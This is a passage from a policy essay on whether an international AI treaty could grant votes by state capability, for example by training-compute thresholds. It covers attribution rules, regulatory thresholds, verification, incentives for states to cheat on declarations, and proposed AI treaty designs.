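The enforcement conjecture was poorly supported. Koremenos and colleagues point out that institutions rarely expel members, so exclusion is a weak punishment in practice. It can also be self-defeating. Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach studied environmental agreements in which one country pollutes and another suffers. If German factories pollute a river that flows into the Netherlands, an agreement without Germany does nothing for the Dutch. The state causing the problem has to be a member, and the states it harms may have to pay it to join.

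The idea that membership acts as a signal has more support, notably from Andrew Kydd's study of NATO. NATO expected new members to have firmly established democracy, civilian control of the army and no ethnic or border disputes with their neighbours. Kydd found that these criteria built trust among the new members, and that they softened the distrust that enlargement caused in Russia by showing that NATO would not admit just any state. Because the criteria mostly test conduct, they show that an entry test can reveal intentions but give little support to a test of strength.

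Koremenos and colleagues recruited the researchers who did these studies and let them choose which conjectures to address. Two or three cases also cannot establish a general rule. Koremenos and colleagues recognise some of these limits, and in the abstract of *Rational Design* they acknowledge a "need for theoretical reformulation" on membership.

Most later work is on other questions. Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019), in *The Basic Set-Up*, used data on 76 organisations from 1950 to 2010 to test a theory about whether members share a community or only a task. According to Debre's summary of their work in the roundtable, organisations based on a common identity seldom enlarge, and only when newcomers adopt the group's norms. Columbia SIPA's *Who Joins the Club* emphasises geopolitics. Vague criteria let members admit their allies and delay or reject their rivals, or demand more from them. The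 result of a test applied this way depends mainly on the applicant's relations with existing members. None of this research directly tests whether capable states make more committed members.

### When a costly test selects the wrong state

A costly test separates two kinds of state only under a particular condition. The vote must be worth more than the test costs the state that the regime wants, and less than the test costs the state that it does not want:

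cost to the wanted state < value of the vote < cost to the unwanted state

The relevant cost is net of any benefit the state gets from the activity itself. Suppose a vote is worth 10 to every state, and applicants must run an open science programme. The programme's net cost is 6 for a state that wants the science and 12 for one that does not, so only the first gains by applying.

Suppose an AI treaty instead requires a large training cluster, a set of linked AI chips, that costs 20. A state determined to race ahead in AI wants the cluster anyway and gets a benefit worth 14 from it, so its net cost of passing the test is only 6. A cautious state gets a benefit worth only 8, so its net cost is 12.

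| Test | Net gain for the state the regime wants | Net gain for the state it does not want | Who applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open science programme | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 12 = −2 | Only the state that wants the science |
| Training cluster | 10 − 12 = −2 | 10 − 6 = 4 | Only the racer |

The cluster is as expensive a signal as the science programme, but it selects the wrong state. Changing the value of the vote cannot make the cautious state the only applicant, because the test always costs it more than it costs the racer. If the vote were worth 15, both states would apply, and if it were worth 5, neither would.

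Even the science programme works as a test only within limits. If a vote were worth 15, a state with no interest in science would also pay for the programme to get one. Votes may become more valuable as a regime gains power, so a programme that once showed which states were interested in science can stop doing so. Their value may also differ between states, since a government that plans to block every restriction might value a vote more than a government that plans to cooperate.

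A defender could add a requirement that is a greater burden for the racer than for the cautious state. Koremenos and colleagues note that a state's willingness to accept inspections reveals something about its goals before any inspector arrives. If accepting inspectors is a burden of 3 for the cautious state and 11 for the racer, only the cautious state will agree to it in return for a vote worth 10. But then the inspections alone separate the two states. Adding the cluster requirement would raise the cautious state's burden to 15, which is more than the vote is worth, and keep it out.

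A state's capability shows that it can do harm or good, but not what it intends to do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon State is an extreme case, because countries met it by doing what the treaty was written to stop others from doing. Two of the arguments for capability thresholds are therefore in tension when a state is racing to develop a technology. Its power to wreck the regime is a reason to give it a vote, but if the threshold is meant to test commitment, racing ought to disqualify it.

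### The claims of everyone else

People outside the capable states can answer all of these arguments by pointing out that the decisions will affect them too. A nuclear accident can harm neighboring countries that have no reactors, and a dangerous AI system can harm countries that have no AI chips. If those affected by a decision should have a say in it, the right to decide should not depend on capability.

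Buchanan and Keohane take this concern seriously but do not accept its strongest form. They argue that the consent of governments is not enough to give a global institution the right to rule. Many governments do not represent their people, and a weak democracy has little real choice about joining a body like the WTO, because it would lose too much by staying out. Democracies also tend to neglect the interests of foreigners. Buchanan and Keohane criticize the World Bank for having been accountable to the wrong people, mainly its biggest donors. A regime run by a few capable states could have the same fault.

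They reject two obvious remedies, however. They consider it unacceptable to give every state a veto over whether an institution is legitimate, because tyrannies would have one too. Worldwide democracy is out of reach because no global public or political structure exists to support it. Instead, they look for the continuing consent of democratic states, respect for basic human rights, benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better, and conduct that reasonably matches the institution's own rules. The institution must also give outsiders the information they need to criticise it, and be able to revise its goals and whom it answers to.

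A capability threshold could meet this standard, since Buchanan and Keohane do not currently require everyone affected to take part. But it would fail if members repeatedly made political decisions under a technical test, as the IAEA Board did when it treated Egypt as more advanced than South Africa, because their conduct would not match their rules. It would also fail if outsiders could never get the members to reconsider it.

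The other objection is that states are equals in law. Article 2(1) of the UN Charter bases the organisation on the "sovereign equality" of its members. In *Sovereign (In)equality in the Evolution of the International System*, Viola, Snidal and Zürn (2015) divide sovereign equality into three parts. Functional equality means that every state is independent and none may command another. Legal equality means that the same law applies consistently to all states. Political equality concerns representation and votes, and in practice it may mean one vote each or merely being represented.

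A threshold that sets the same test for every state can satisfy legal equality while denying political equality to the states that fail. Defenders of an activity test, unlike those of a cut-off date, can at least reply that any state may pass it later.

Unequal rights are also an old feature of international law. Simpson (2004), in *Great powers and outlaw states*, describes how a legal order based on sovereign equality has accommodated the great powers since the early nineteenth century. He calls one form of this "legalised hegemony", which Simpson (2012) also defines in *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux*. Minor powers recognise an elite's superior status as a political fact, and this status gives the elite constitutional privileges and duties. Members of the elite treat one another roughly as equals. A new treaty that gave votes only to capable states would therefore have many precedents,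 but these show only that states have tolerated such arrangements, not that the arrangements are fair.

Lora Anne Viola's *The Closure of the International System* (2020) explains why equality and privilege often appear together. When an institution admits more members, the established ones try to protect their position through special voting rights, conditions on entry or smaller clubs within it. Her cases include the founding of the UN, its later expansion and the G20. On this account, opening an AI treaty to every state could increase the pressure to reserve important decisions for a few states. Newman, introducing the roundtable on her book, worries that such criticism could paralyze reform if people come to fear that every change will create new inequalities.

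The objections are therefore strongest against privileges the regime doesn't need. A state that could wreck an AI treaty might reasonably demand the power to block certain limits on its own training runs. It would have more trouble justifying a power to deny other states a vote, unless each new voting state would also gain a veto.

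## Training compute as a test of a state's standing

An AI treaty that reserved votes for capable states would need a measure of capability. The IAEA's 1988 working group gave up on finding a single measure for nuclear technology. Training compute seems more promising because it is one number and AI regulators already use it, although basing votes on it is still hypothetical.

### What a treaty could count

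The closest equivalent to a nuclear test would be the largest training run that a state's developers have completed. A single run by one company would be enough to qualify the state. But often only the company knows how much compute the run used, and one run does not show that the state could repeat it.

Large concentrations of installed AI chips are hard to conceal. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and needed as much power as 250,000 households. But a country whose data centres only ran chatbots could pass a test based on installed chips without ever having trained a model.

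A treaty could instead count the models above some training-compute threshold that a state's developers have released. Outsiders can at least see that these models exist. The count would miss models that companies or armies keep private, and a state with three mid-sized models would score higher than a state with one very large one.

A test based on control of chip production would favour a very different group of states. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a single company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observed that many steps in the AI supply chain can each be carried out by only one to three companies. By comparison, each of the dual-use nuclear goods on international export lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Deciding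 which step matters is difficult because the answer changes. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the bottlenecks in AI chip output in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and the advanced packaging that joins the two. The processors themselves did not limit output, so a treaty written around them would have overlooked the memory makers.

### Which state gets the credit

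Each of these measures needs a rule for deciding which country gets the credit. A simple rule is to credit a model to the country where its developer has its headquarters. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* does roughly this, using the location of the main organisation behind each model. Pilz and colleagues credited computing power to the country where the data centre stands. They warn that a system's location does not establish who owns or uses it, because many customers use these systems remotely through cloud services.

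A treaty could also credit chips to the state of the company that owns them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Another option is to credit chips to the state of the developer that uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* counts the chips a company uses separately from those it owns, and the two figures differ greatly for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their hardware.

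The choice of rule could matter a great deal for a planned data centre campus in the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati company G42 is to build the campus and operate it with several American companies. Epoch AI lists its power capacity as 5 gigawatts, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. If an American developer trained a model there on chips that G42 owned, the run would count for the Emirates under a rule based on location or chip ownership, and for the United States under a rule based on the developer's headquarters. If an American cloud company owned the chips, only the location rule would credit the run to the Emirates.

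A location rule favours states with cheap energy, land and quick permits. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace notes that Gulf states are already offering energy and capital to attract developers. A government that hosts a data centre can let inspectors in or cut the power, which a treaty needs, but hosting does not give it engineers who can train a model. A headquarters rule comes closer to identifying the state that can regulate the people making the decisions, but a company can move its headquarters more easily than its data centres.

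Headquarters can also be ambiguous. Google DeepMind is based in London, while its parent company, Alphabet, is in California. The commentator Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's data by country, divides a multinational model's compute equally among the countries involved. That avoids counting a run twice, but in a treaty it could mean that a run above the threshold qualifies no state. If two states shared a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, each would receive 7.5 × 10^25, and neither would meet a threshold of 10^26.

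### Eight states under five rules

The table applies five hypothetical rules to eight states. The first two rules credit a model to the state where its developer is headquartered, and the next two credit chips to the state where they are installed.

| State | Run above 10^26 FLOP | Released model above 10^25 FLOP | At least 10% of the world's installed AI compute | At least 1 million H100-equivalents, counting planned sites | Leads an essential step in chip production |
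|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes (72%) | Yes (39.7 million) | Yes (chip design) |
| China | Unclear | Probably | Borderline (about 10%) | No (0.4 million) | No |
| France | Probably not | Probably | No | Yes (2.4 million) | No |
| United Kingdom | Only through Google DeepMind | Only through Google DeepMind | No | No (0.12 million) | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Probably not | Probably not | No | Yes (23.1 million) | No |
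| Taiwan | Probably not | Probably not | No | No (outside the top ten) | Yes (manufacturing) |
| Netherlands | Probably not | Probably not | No | No (outside the top ten) | Yes (lithography) |
| South Korea | Probably not | Probably not | No | Yes (5.1 million) | Yes (memory) |

Only the United States passes every test. The entries for training runs are partly judgements, because developers seldom publish how much compute they use. In Poleg's chart, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models, which suggests that few large runs take place elsewhere. France probably meets the lower threshold because of Mistral, its leading developer.

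The shares of installed compute come mainly from Epoch AI, which used customs records and domestic production data. It estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for all other countries. Pilz and colleagues' data for March 2025 show 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union, so France and the Netherlands must each have had less than 5% of the total. The data set covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity, but Pilz and colleagues consider the national shares broadly representative. They call the British role marginal, and Epoch AI uses the same word for France.

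The fourth rule produces the strangest group. Its figures come from *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by TRG Datacenters, which sells data centre services. The ten listed countries total about 79 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's entire stock at a little over 15 million. The ranking must therefore include many sites that have not been built. It places the Emirates second and China seventh, and is useless as a description of AI power in 2025. But a treaty that accepted announcements as evidence would get a similar result.

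The announced sites may not change the shares much, even if they go ahead. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which assumes that most of them will, projects that all countries outside the United States, China and Europe will together have about 11% of the world's compute by the end of the decade. The Emirates and South Korea would have to share that with Saudi Arabia, India, Canada, Brazil and others. The forecast puts Europe's share lower still, with France holding 37% of the European total by 2031, so France would have about 4% of the world's compute at most.

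Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea pass the test in the last column but fail most of the others. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory. China makes AI chips too, but Epoch AI expects its leading producer, Huawei, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A treaty could hardly control the supply of chips without the three smaller producers, yet a threshold based on training runs would leave them without a vote.

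### The thresholds regulators use

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as a possible "systemic risk" unless evidence shows otherwise. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). On 24 August its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

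Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the compute threshold to spare their own companies, and that the Commission could do so through secondary legislation. In April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months.

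New York's RAISE Act sets a threshold ten times as high, covering models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). All developers of such models must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register with the state and publish a safety framework. California's frontier AI law has been in effect since January 2026, and one in Illinois starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

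Regulators would prefer to measure dangerous abilities directly, but Belfield points out that they often learn about these only after a developer has trained or even released the model. Compute is available earlier. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, give four reasons for using it:

- It tends to rise with a model's capabilities.
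- A developer can estimate it before training starts.
- Outsiders can check it without seeing the developer's secrets.
- It follows cost, so the duties fall on companies that can afford them.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recounts that Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in 2024 as an "initial filter" for models that might be risky. Sara Hooker objected that the link between compute and capability is an observed pattern, not a scientific law, which limits compute's value as a measure of risk. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, still consider compute the best measure available before a model's release, but acknowledge that its link with capability has weakened.

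### Why a line for companies does not suit a vote

Errors matter less when a threshold is only an initial filter, as it is in the EU. A harmless model above the EU's threshold creates some unnecessary work for its developer, and the AI Office can still classify a dangerous model below it as a systemic risk on other grounds. In a treaty, the test result would be final, so a state slightly below the threshold would have no vote. The members could set up a panel to correct such errors, but the panel would then have the discretion that a numerical test was supposed to remove.

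Regulators also choose thresholds for reasons unrelated to a right to decide. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, partly because the lower one would cover more models than officials could examine properly. They wanted it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Officials' workload is a sensible reason to exempt a company from scrutiny, but not to deny a government a vote.

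Proposals for international agreements use even lower thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, most of which would trigger strict oversight. A cautious regulator might want a low threshold, but 10^21 FLOP would be almost meaningless as a test of a state's capability, since one chip performing 10^15 operations a second could reach it in 12 days.

Double counting is also a bigger problem for voting rights than for regulation. Belfield describes a government that wants to be sure about both models trained on its territory and models from companies based there. Two governments can regulate the same training run on those grounds, and the overlap may make the regulation safer. But if both received a vote for the run, one company could create several voting states by putting data centres in different countries.

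Finally, regulators put duties on the largest developers because they might cause harm, without concluding that those developers should also write the rules. Giving votes only to states above a compute threshold would let those states write the rules, so it needs a separate justification, such as their power to wreck the regime.

### How a fixed number drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Suppose that efficiency triples every year. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take a third as much in a year and a twenty-seventh as much in three years:

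10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

A state that trained such a model in the third year would have the same ability as the first states to qualify but would fail a test fixed at 10^26. To keep the required ability constant, the treaty would have to lower its threshold every year.

Growth in the largest training runs, however, is a reason to raise the threshold over time. Pilz and colleagues report that the compute used in these runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. A relative test would keep up, for example by requiring a run at least one tenth as large as the largest in the world. Erben and colleagues mention a similar moving threshold for regulators. The largest run is about 10^27 FLOP, roughly the size of GPT-6 Astra's, so a one-tenth test would currently require 10^26 FLOP and would initially match the fixed test.

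Suppose that the largest run then grows fourfold a year, while another state starts at one fifth of it and grows threefold.

| Years from now | Line that keeps the ability constant | Largest run in the world | One-tenth test | The state's largest run | Its share of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 20% |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^27 | 4.0 × 10^26 | 6.0 × 10^26 | 15% |
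| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.8 × 10^27 | 11% |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^28 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 5.4 × 10^27 | 8% |

After three years the state has fallen to about one twelfth of the largest run:

1/5 × (3/4)^3 ≈ 0.084

The state has lost its vote under the relative test, even though its training runs are 27 times as large as they were and 54 times the fixed threshold. If the frontier grew fivefold a year, the state would fail the relative test before the end of the second year.

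A fixed test has the opposite fault, because it gradually stops excluding anyone with money. Colossus, as it stood in March 2025, would need about two weeks to perform 10^26 operations at 40% of its full speed. Pilz and colleagues project that, if trends continue, the leading system of June 2030 will be about 100 times as fast, which would cut the time to three and a half hours.

Similar problems would arise with equipment. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If a test measured states against the largest site, a state would have to build at that pace to hold its position. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, so it would fail a one-tenth test.

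The right correction depends on why the regime gives capable states a vote. If the reason is that they could do serious damage alone, the line should fall as efficiency improves, because more states would be able to do such damage. If the aim is to limit votes to a small group of leaders, the line should rise with the frontier. In the table, the two lines start equal but differ by a factor of more than 1,700 after three years, so no single adjustment can serve both purposes.

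### What a training total leaves out

Judging by recent models, training compute seems to be becoming a worse measure of capability even at a given time, which makes drift harder to manage. Anthropic says that most of its 2026 models took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train, so a one-tenth test might exclude a state whose models were close to the best in the world.

Reinforcement learning makes total training compute uncertain. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the training process then adjusts the parameters. Writing the attempts involves the same kind of computation as answering users, so a treaty's drafters have to decide whether to count it as training. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^25 FLOP on the first stage of training, 4 × 10^25 on generating attempts and 1 × 10^25 on adjusting the parameters. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 with the attempts and 7 ×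 10^25 without them, so a state's vote could depend on the definition.

Erben and colleagues suggest counting all computation that contributes directly to changes in a model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They warn that any definition encourages developers to build systems that avoid its intended effect while technically complying with it. Unlike those developers, a government seeking a vote would want a higher total, so it would argue for including all computation.

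Models can also gain ability after training. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did better on hard problems by doing more computation before it answered. Heim, Koessler and Hooker published their 2024 papers before OpenAI released o1. A state's power also depends on how much compute it has for running models. Two states might have trained equally large models, while one had enough chips to run a few thousand copies and the other had enough to run millions. A test based on total training compute would treat them as equals.

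Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, separates capability from compute more directly. Suppose the treaty's threshold is 10^26 FLOP. A company in state A uses that much to train a large model, and a company in state B trains a smaller one on its outputs with 10^24 FLOP. If the treaty counted only the second company's own compute, B would fall short by a factor of 100, although its model might do much of what A's model does. If it also counted the compute used to train the first model, one large run would qualify both states, and B would gain a vote without showing that it could train a frontier model from scratch.

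Distributed training mainly makes it harder to attribute a training run to one state. Google reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 across several supercomputers, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. Pilz and colleagues expect power shortages to make this more common, because a leading supercomputer in 2030 would need about 9 gigawatts at a single site. They suggest analysts may have to look at a company's total computing capacity rather than individual supercomputers. If the sites are in different countries, a rule based on location has to divide the run among those countries. Several medium-sized states could also use distributed training to train one large model together, and the treaty would need to specify whether that earned them one vote, several or none.

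### Checking a state's claim

The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists, considers some facts about AI development verifiable now or in the near future, including the amount of compute, its location, and its division between training and running models. Verifying what a model can do is harder, because even developers cannot reliably interpret its inner workings. A treaty based on compute would therefore be easier to police than one based on capability.

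Inspectors could estimate the computation in a declared training run from both the hardware and the model, then compare the results, as Erben and colleagues recommend. On the hardware side, a hundred thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and working at 40% of full speed, perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. On the model side, training a standard design takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training data, so a model with 10^12 parameters and 1.7 × 10^13 tokens would also need about 10^26. If the state had only 20,000 such chips, the run would have taken 145 days, and a claim to have finished it in a month would be false.

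An undeclared training run is harder to find. Cloud providers could identify their largest customers, as banks do, and regulators could keep a register of big computing clusters. Employees could report violations if the law protected them. Inspectors could also look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Erben and colleagues doubt that comprehensive checks are feasible without new laws or international agreements, and a developer can rent capacity in another country to avoid checks at home.

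Counting a country's chips can be difficult even for specialists. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Adding Epoch AI's figure of roughly 1.2 million for legal and home-made chips gives a total between 1.5 and 2.8 million, or 10% to 19% of a world stock of 15 million. China's standing in a regime with a 10% test could therefore depend on which estimate of smuggled chips the judges accepted.

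Trade statistics can reveal some of what a government does not report. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But the evidence is indirect, and a state could dispute it.

Verification could also be built into the chips. The Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree on whether this could work between rival states. The most optimistic expect production at scale within two years, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

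### Exaggeration and concealment

The direction in which a state would cheat depends on what a high figure brings.

| Measure | To gain a vote, a state might | To avoid a duty, a state might |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | Perform wasteful operations, or add separate runs together | Divide one run into several, or train abroad |
| Installed chips | Include planned sites, broken chips or chips that another state also claims | Leave out secret or smuggled chips, or rent capacity abroad |
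| Released models above a line | Train a needlessly large model | Keep the model unreleased, or distil a smaller one |

Wasteful training is the hardest kind of exaggeration to deal with, because the declaration would be true. A government could pay a company to repeat the same data many times, and an honest audit would confirm that the chips had performed 10^26 operations. The state would get a vote even though its model was mediocre. To prevent this, inspectors would have to reverse the check that Erben and colleagues propose and look for models that perform unusually badly for their compute. They would then be judging capability, and the main attraction of a compute test was that it avoided such judgements.

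A treaty could use the same audited figure to set a state's rights and duties. A state that exaggerated its compute would then move closer to a vote but also to inspections or limits, so it would have less reason to exaggerate. This would work only if the duties were a real burden, and a state that valued the vote highly enough might exaggerate anyway. If the treaty used different measures for rights and duties, a state could report a large stock of chips to qualify for a vote and small training runs to escape the limits.

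Some governments might prefer to understate their compute even when a vote was at stake. The Scientific Advisory Board warns that basic facts such as the location or capacity of a data centre can reveal other strategic information. China would also have to declare chips that the United States regards as contraband, and risk exposing the companies that supplied them.

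## Who would decide in proposed AI agreements

Researchers have drafted several international agreements to limit or supervise the most powerful AI models. Most of these drafts use training compute to decide which models need oversight, but not which states get a vote. They assign decision-making power in other ways, such as naming two countries or relying on existing national institutes, though they often choose those states for their AI capability.

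### A council of the United States and China

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

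The draft aims for every state to join, but an Executive Council would govern the agreement, and its only initial members are the United States and China. The Council sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the head of a technical body that does the daily work. It decides by consensus, and each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. The Council may invite other Parties to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but they have no vote. Only Council members fund the regular budget.

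Even two members can deadlock. If developers found a way to get the same capability from a third of the compute, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the ban's threshold from 10^24 to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. If China agreed and the United States did not, the old threshold would return. Scher and colleagues value consensus because it protects the rules from short-term pressure to relax them, but it also makes the rules just as hard to tighten.

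The text gives some powers to the United States and China by name. A training run between the two limits needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either can refuse. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10^22 operations in about a week, so a university in Brazil with similar equipment might need permission from both countries for a fairly modest experiment. The technical body must also give all its information to the American and Chinese governments so they can make their own checks. A third state that joined the Council would gain a veto over its decisions but would not gain these powers unless the Council amended the text.

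### The position of the other Parties

Any Party could request an inspection of a suspected secret site. The Council would have to approve the request by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Parties could also use their own satellites and other intelligence, but few states can do this as well as those two.

Only the Council can amend the agreement. Other Parties may suggest changes, which the Council must consider but need not adopt, and they may attend a review conference every three years. An amendment takes effect as soon as the Council reaches consensus. This is stricter than the NPT, under which an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

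A Party that disliked an amendment could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable every cluster of AI chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, along with its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still face "Protective Actions", the draft's term for measures ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes, if there were credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. States that never joined would face the same threat, and members would deny them AI chips.

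Taiwan would be in an especially weak position. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but would struggle to become a Party because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept inspections, as it already does with the NPT. It would then have the obligations of a Party with no route to a vote.

### Why two states, and how a third could join

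The draft justifies the Council by what its members could do alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. The agreement therefore needs both countries, and having few decision-makers makes it easier to revise.

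The second estimate also weakens the case for giving only the United States and China a veto. If a third country could defeat the agreement within a few years, it has some of the same claim to one. The draft instead relies on incentives, export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, force to deal with such a country. This is presumably because the United States and China together could coerce almost any other country, while neither could easily coerce the other.

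The draft names the two countries, chosen mainly for their capability, much as the Antarctic Treaty names its original signatories, but it sets no capability threshold. Scher and colleagues expect that other states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development" may join the Council, but leave the choice to negotiation. The Netherlands could point to its lithography machines and France to its permanent seat on the UN Security Council, but neither would know in advance whether that was enough. Nor could a country make its case by training a larger model, because the agreement would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

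They also describe a hypothetical route to such an agreement, without recommending it. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, then exchange confidential information about their data centres and notify each other of large training runs. Other countries could later use the same reporting formats. By the time those countries joined negotiations, the United States and China would have settled much of the method.

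Scher and colleagues compare the Council to "the NPT's Board of Governors", evidently meaning the IAEA's Board. The comparison is loose, because most of that Board's members are elected and none has a veto.

### The same limits with a wider vote

A website accompanying the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which has much of the same wording and the same limits of 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP but very different decision rules. Every Party has one vote in a conference that meets at least once a year. The conference sets overall policy, adopts the budget and elects ten members of a 15-seat council. The other five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon States.

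None of the five has a veto. A majority of the council could order an inspection of an American or Chinese site even if both countries objected. A new member gets a vote in the conference as soon as it joins and can stand for one of the elected seats, which are distributed by region. All Parties contribute to the budget on a scale based on the United Nations scale.

The two drafts show that strict limits on training do not require a council of two. They rest on different assumptions about what the leading states would accept. Washington and Beijing might well refuse to let other countries vote to inspect their data centres, and the treaty would fail without them. But the five reserved seats reflect the 1945 settlement more than the current state of AI. One goes to Russia, but none go to Japan or South Korea, which are both important to the supply of chips.

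### Admission by compliance

In 2024, Belfield proposed an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would set safety standards for frontier models, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits. It could grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes, which then had ten member countries plus the European Union.

Including China would make it harder for countries to undercut one another on safety. But Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely, because of general hostility, China's objections to American chip controls and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency would exclude the country with the second-largest stock of AI compute for political reasons, while including several countries with very little.

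Members of a separate Secure Chips Agreement would enforce the standards by stopping exports of large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that did not comply. To gain access, a country would have to regulate its frontier developers and keep track of its chips. If it failed, the members could reconsider once it improved. Belfield borrows the idea from the NPT's controls on nuclear exports, but his test for access has no cut-off date.

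A country that complied would get chips but no vote, and Belfield does not propose a voting rule for either the agency or the agreement. Much of the practical power would lie with the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because the chip controls need only these producers' active participation. Capability would therefore still matter as a source of bargaining power.

Belfield lists hierarchy among the scheme's disadvantages. He expects critics to say, as they do of the NPT, that it creates "an unfair divide" between states that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many advanced chips, might resent having to satisfy the agency first. He replies that American export controls already affect the whole market, and that his scheme would at least give excluded countries, including China, a way to regain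 access.

That is a fair comparison with existing policy, but it doesn't settle who would judge compliance. Chinese officials might doubt that a body made up of American allies would ever find China compliant. The Antarctic record partly supports that worry, since applicants there have had to satisfy political rivals as well as a scientific test.

Scholefield and colleagues describe a related plan by Robert Trager and others for an International AI Organisation. The organisation would certify states that enforce international standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Certification would also depend on conduct, so a country with no frontier developer could qualify.

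### An allied project led from Washington

Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier AI together, with companies such as Nvidia, Google's parent Alphabet and OpenAI. The allies would include Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, Australia and some members of the European Union. They would contribute chips, researchers and energy, and help pay for a project that might cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

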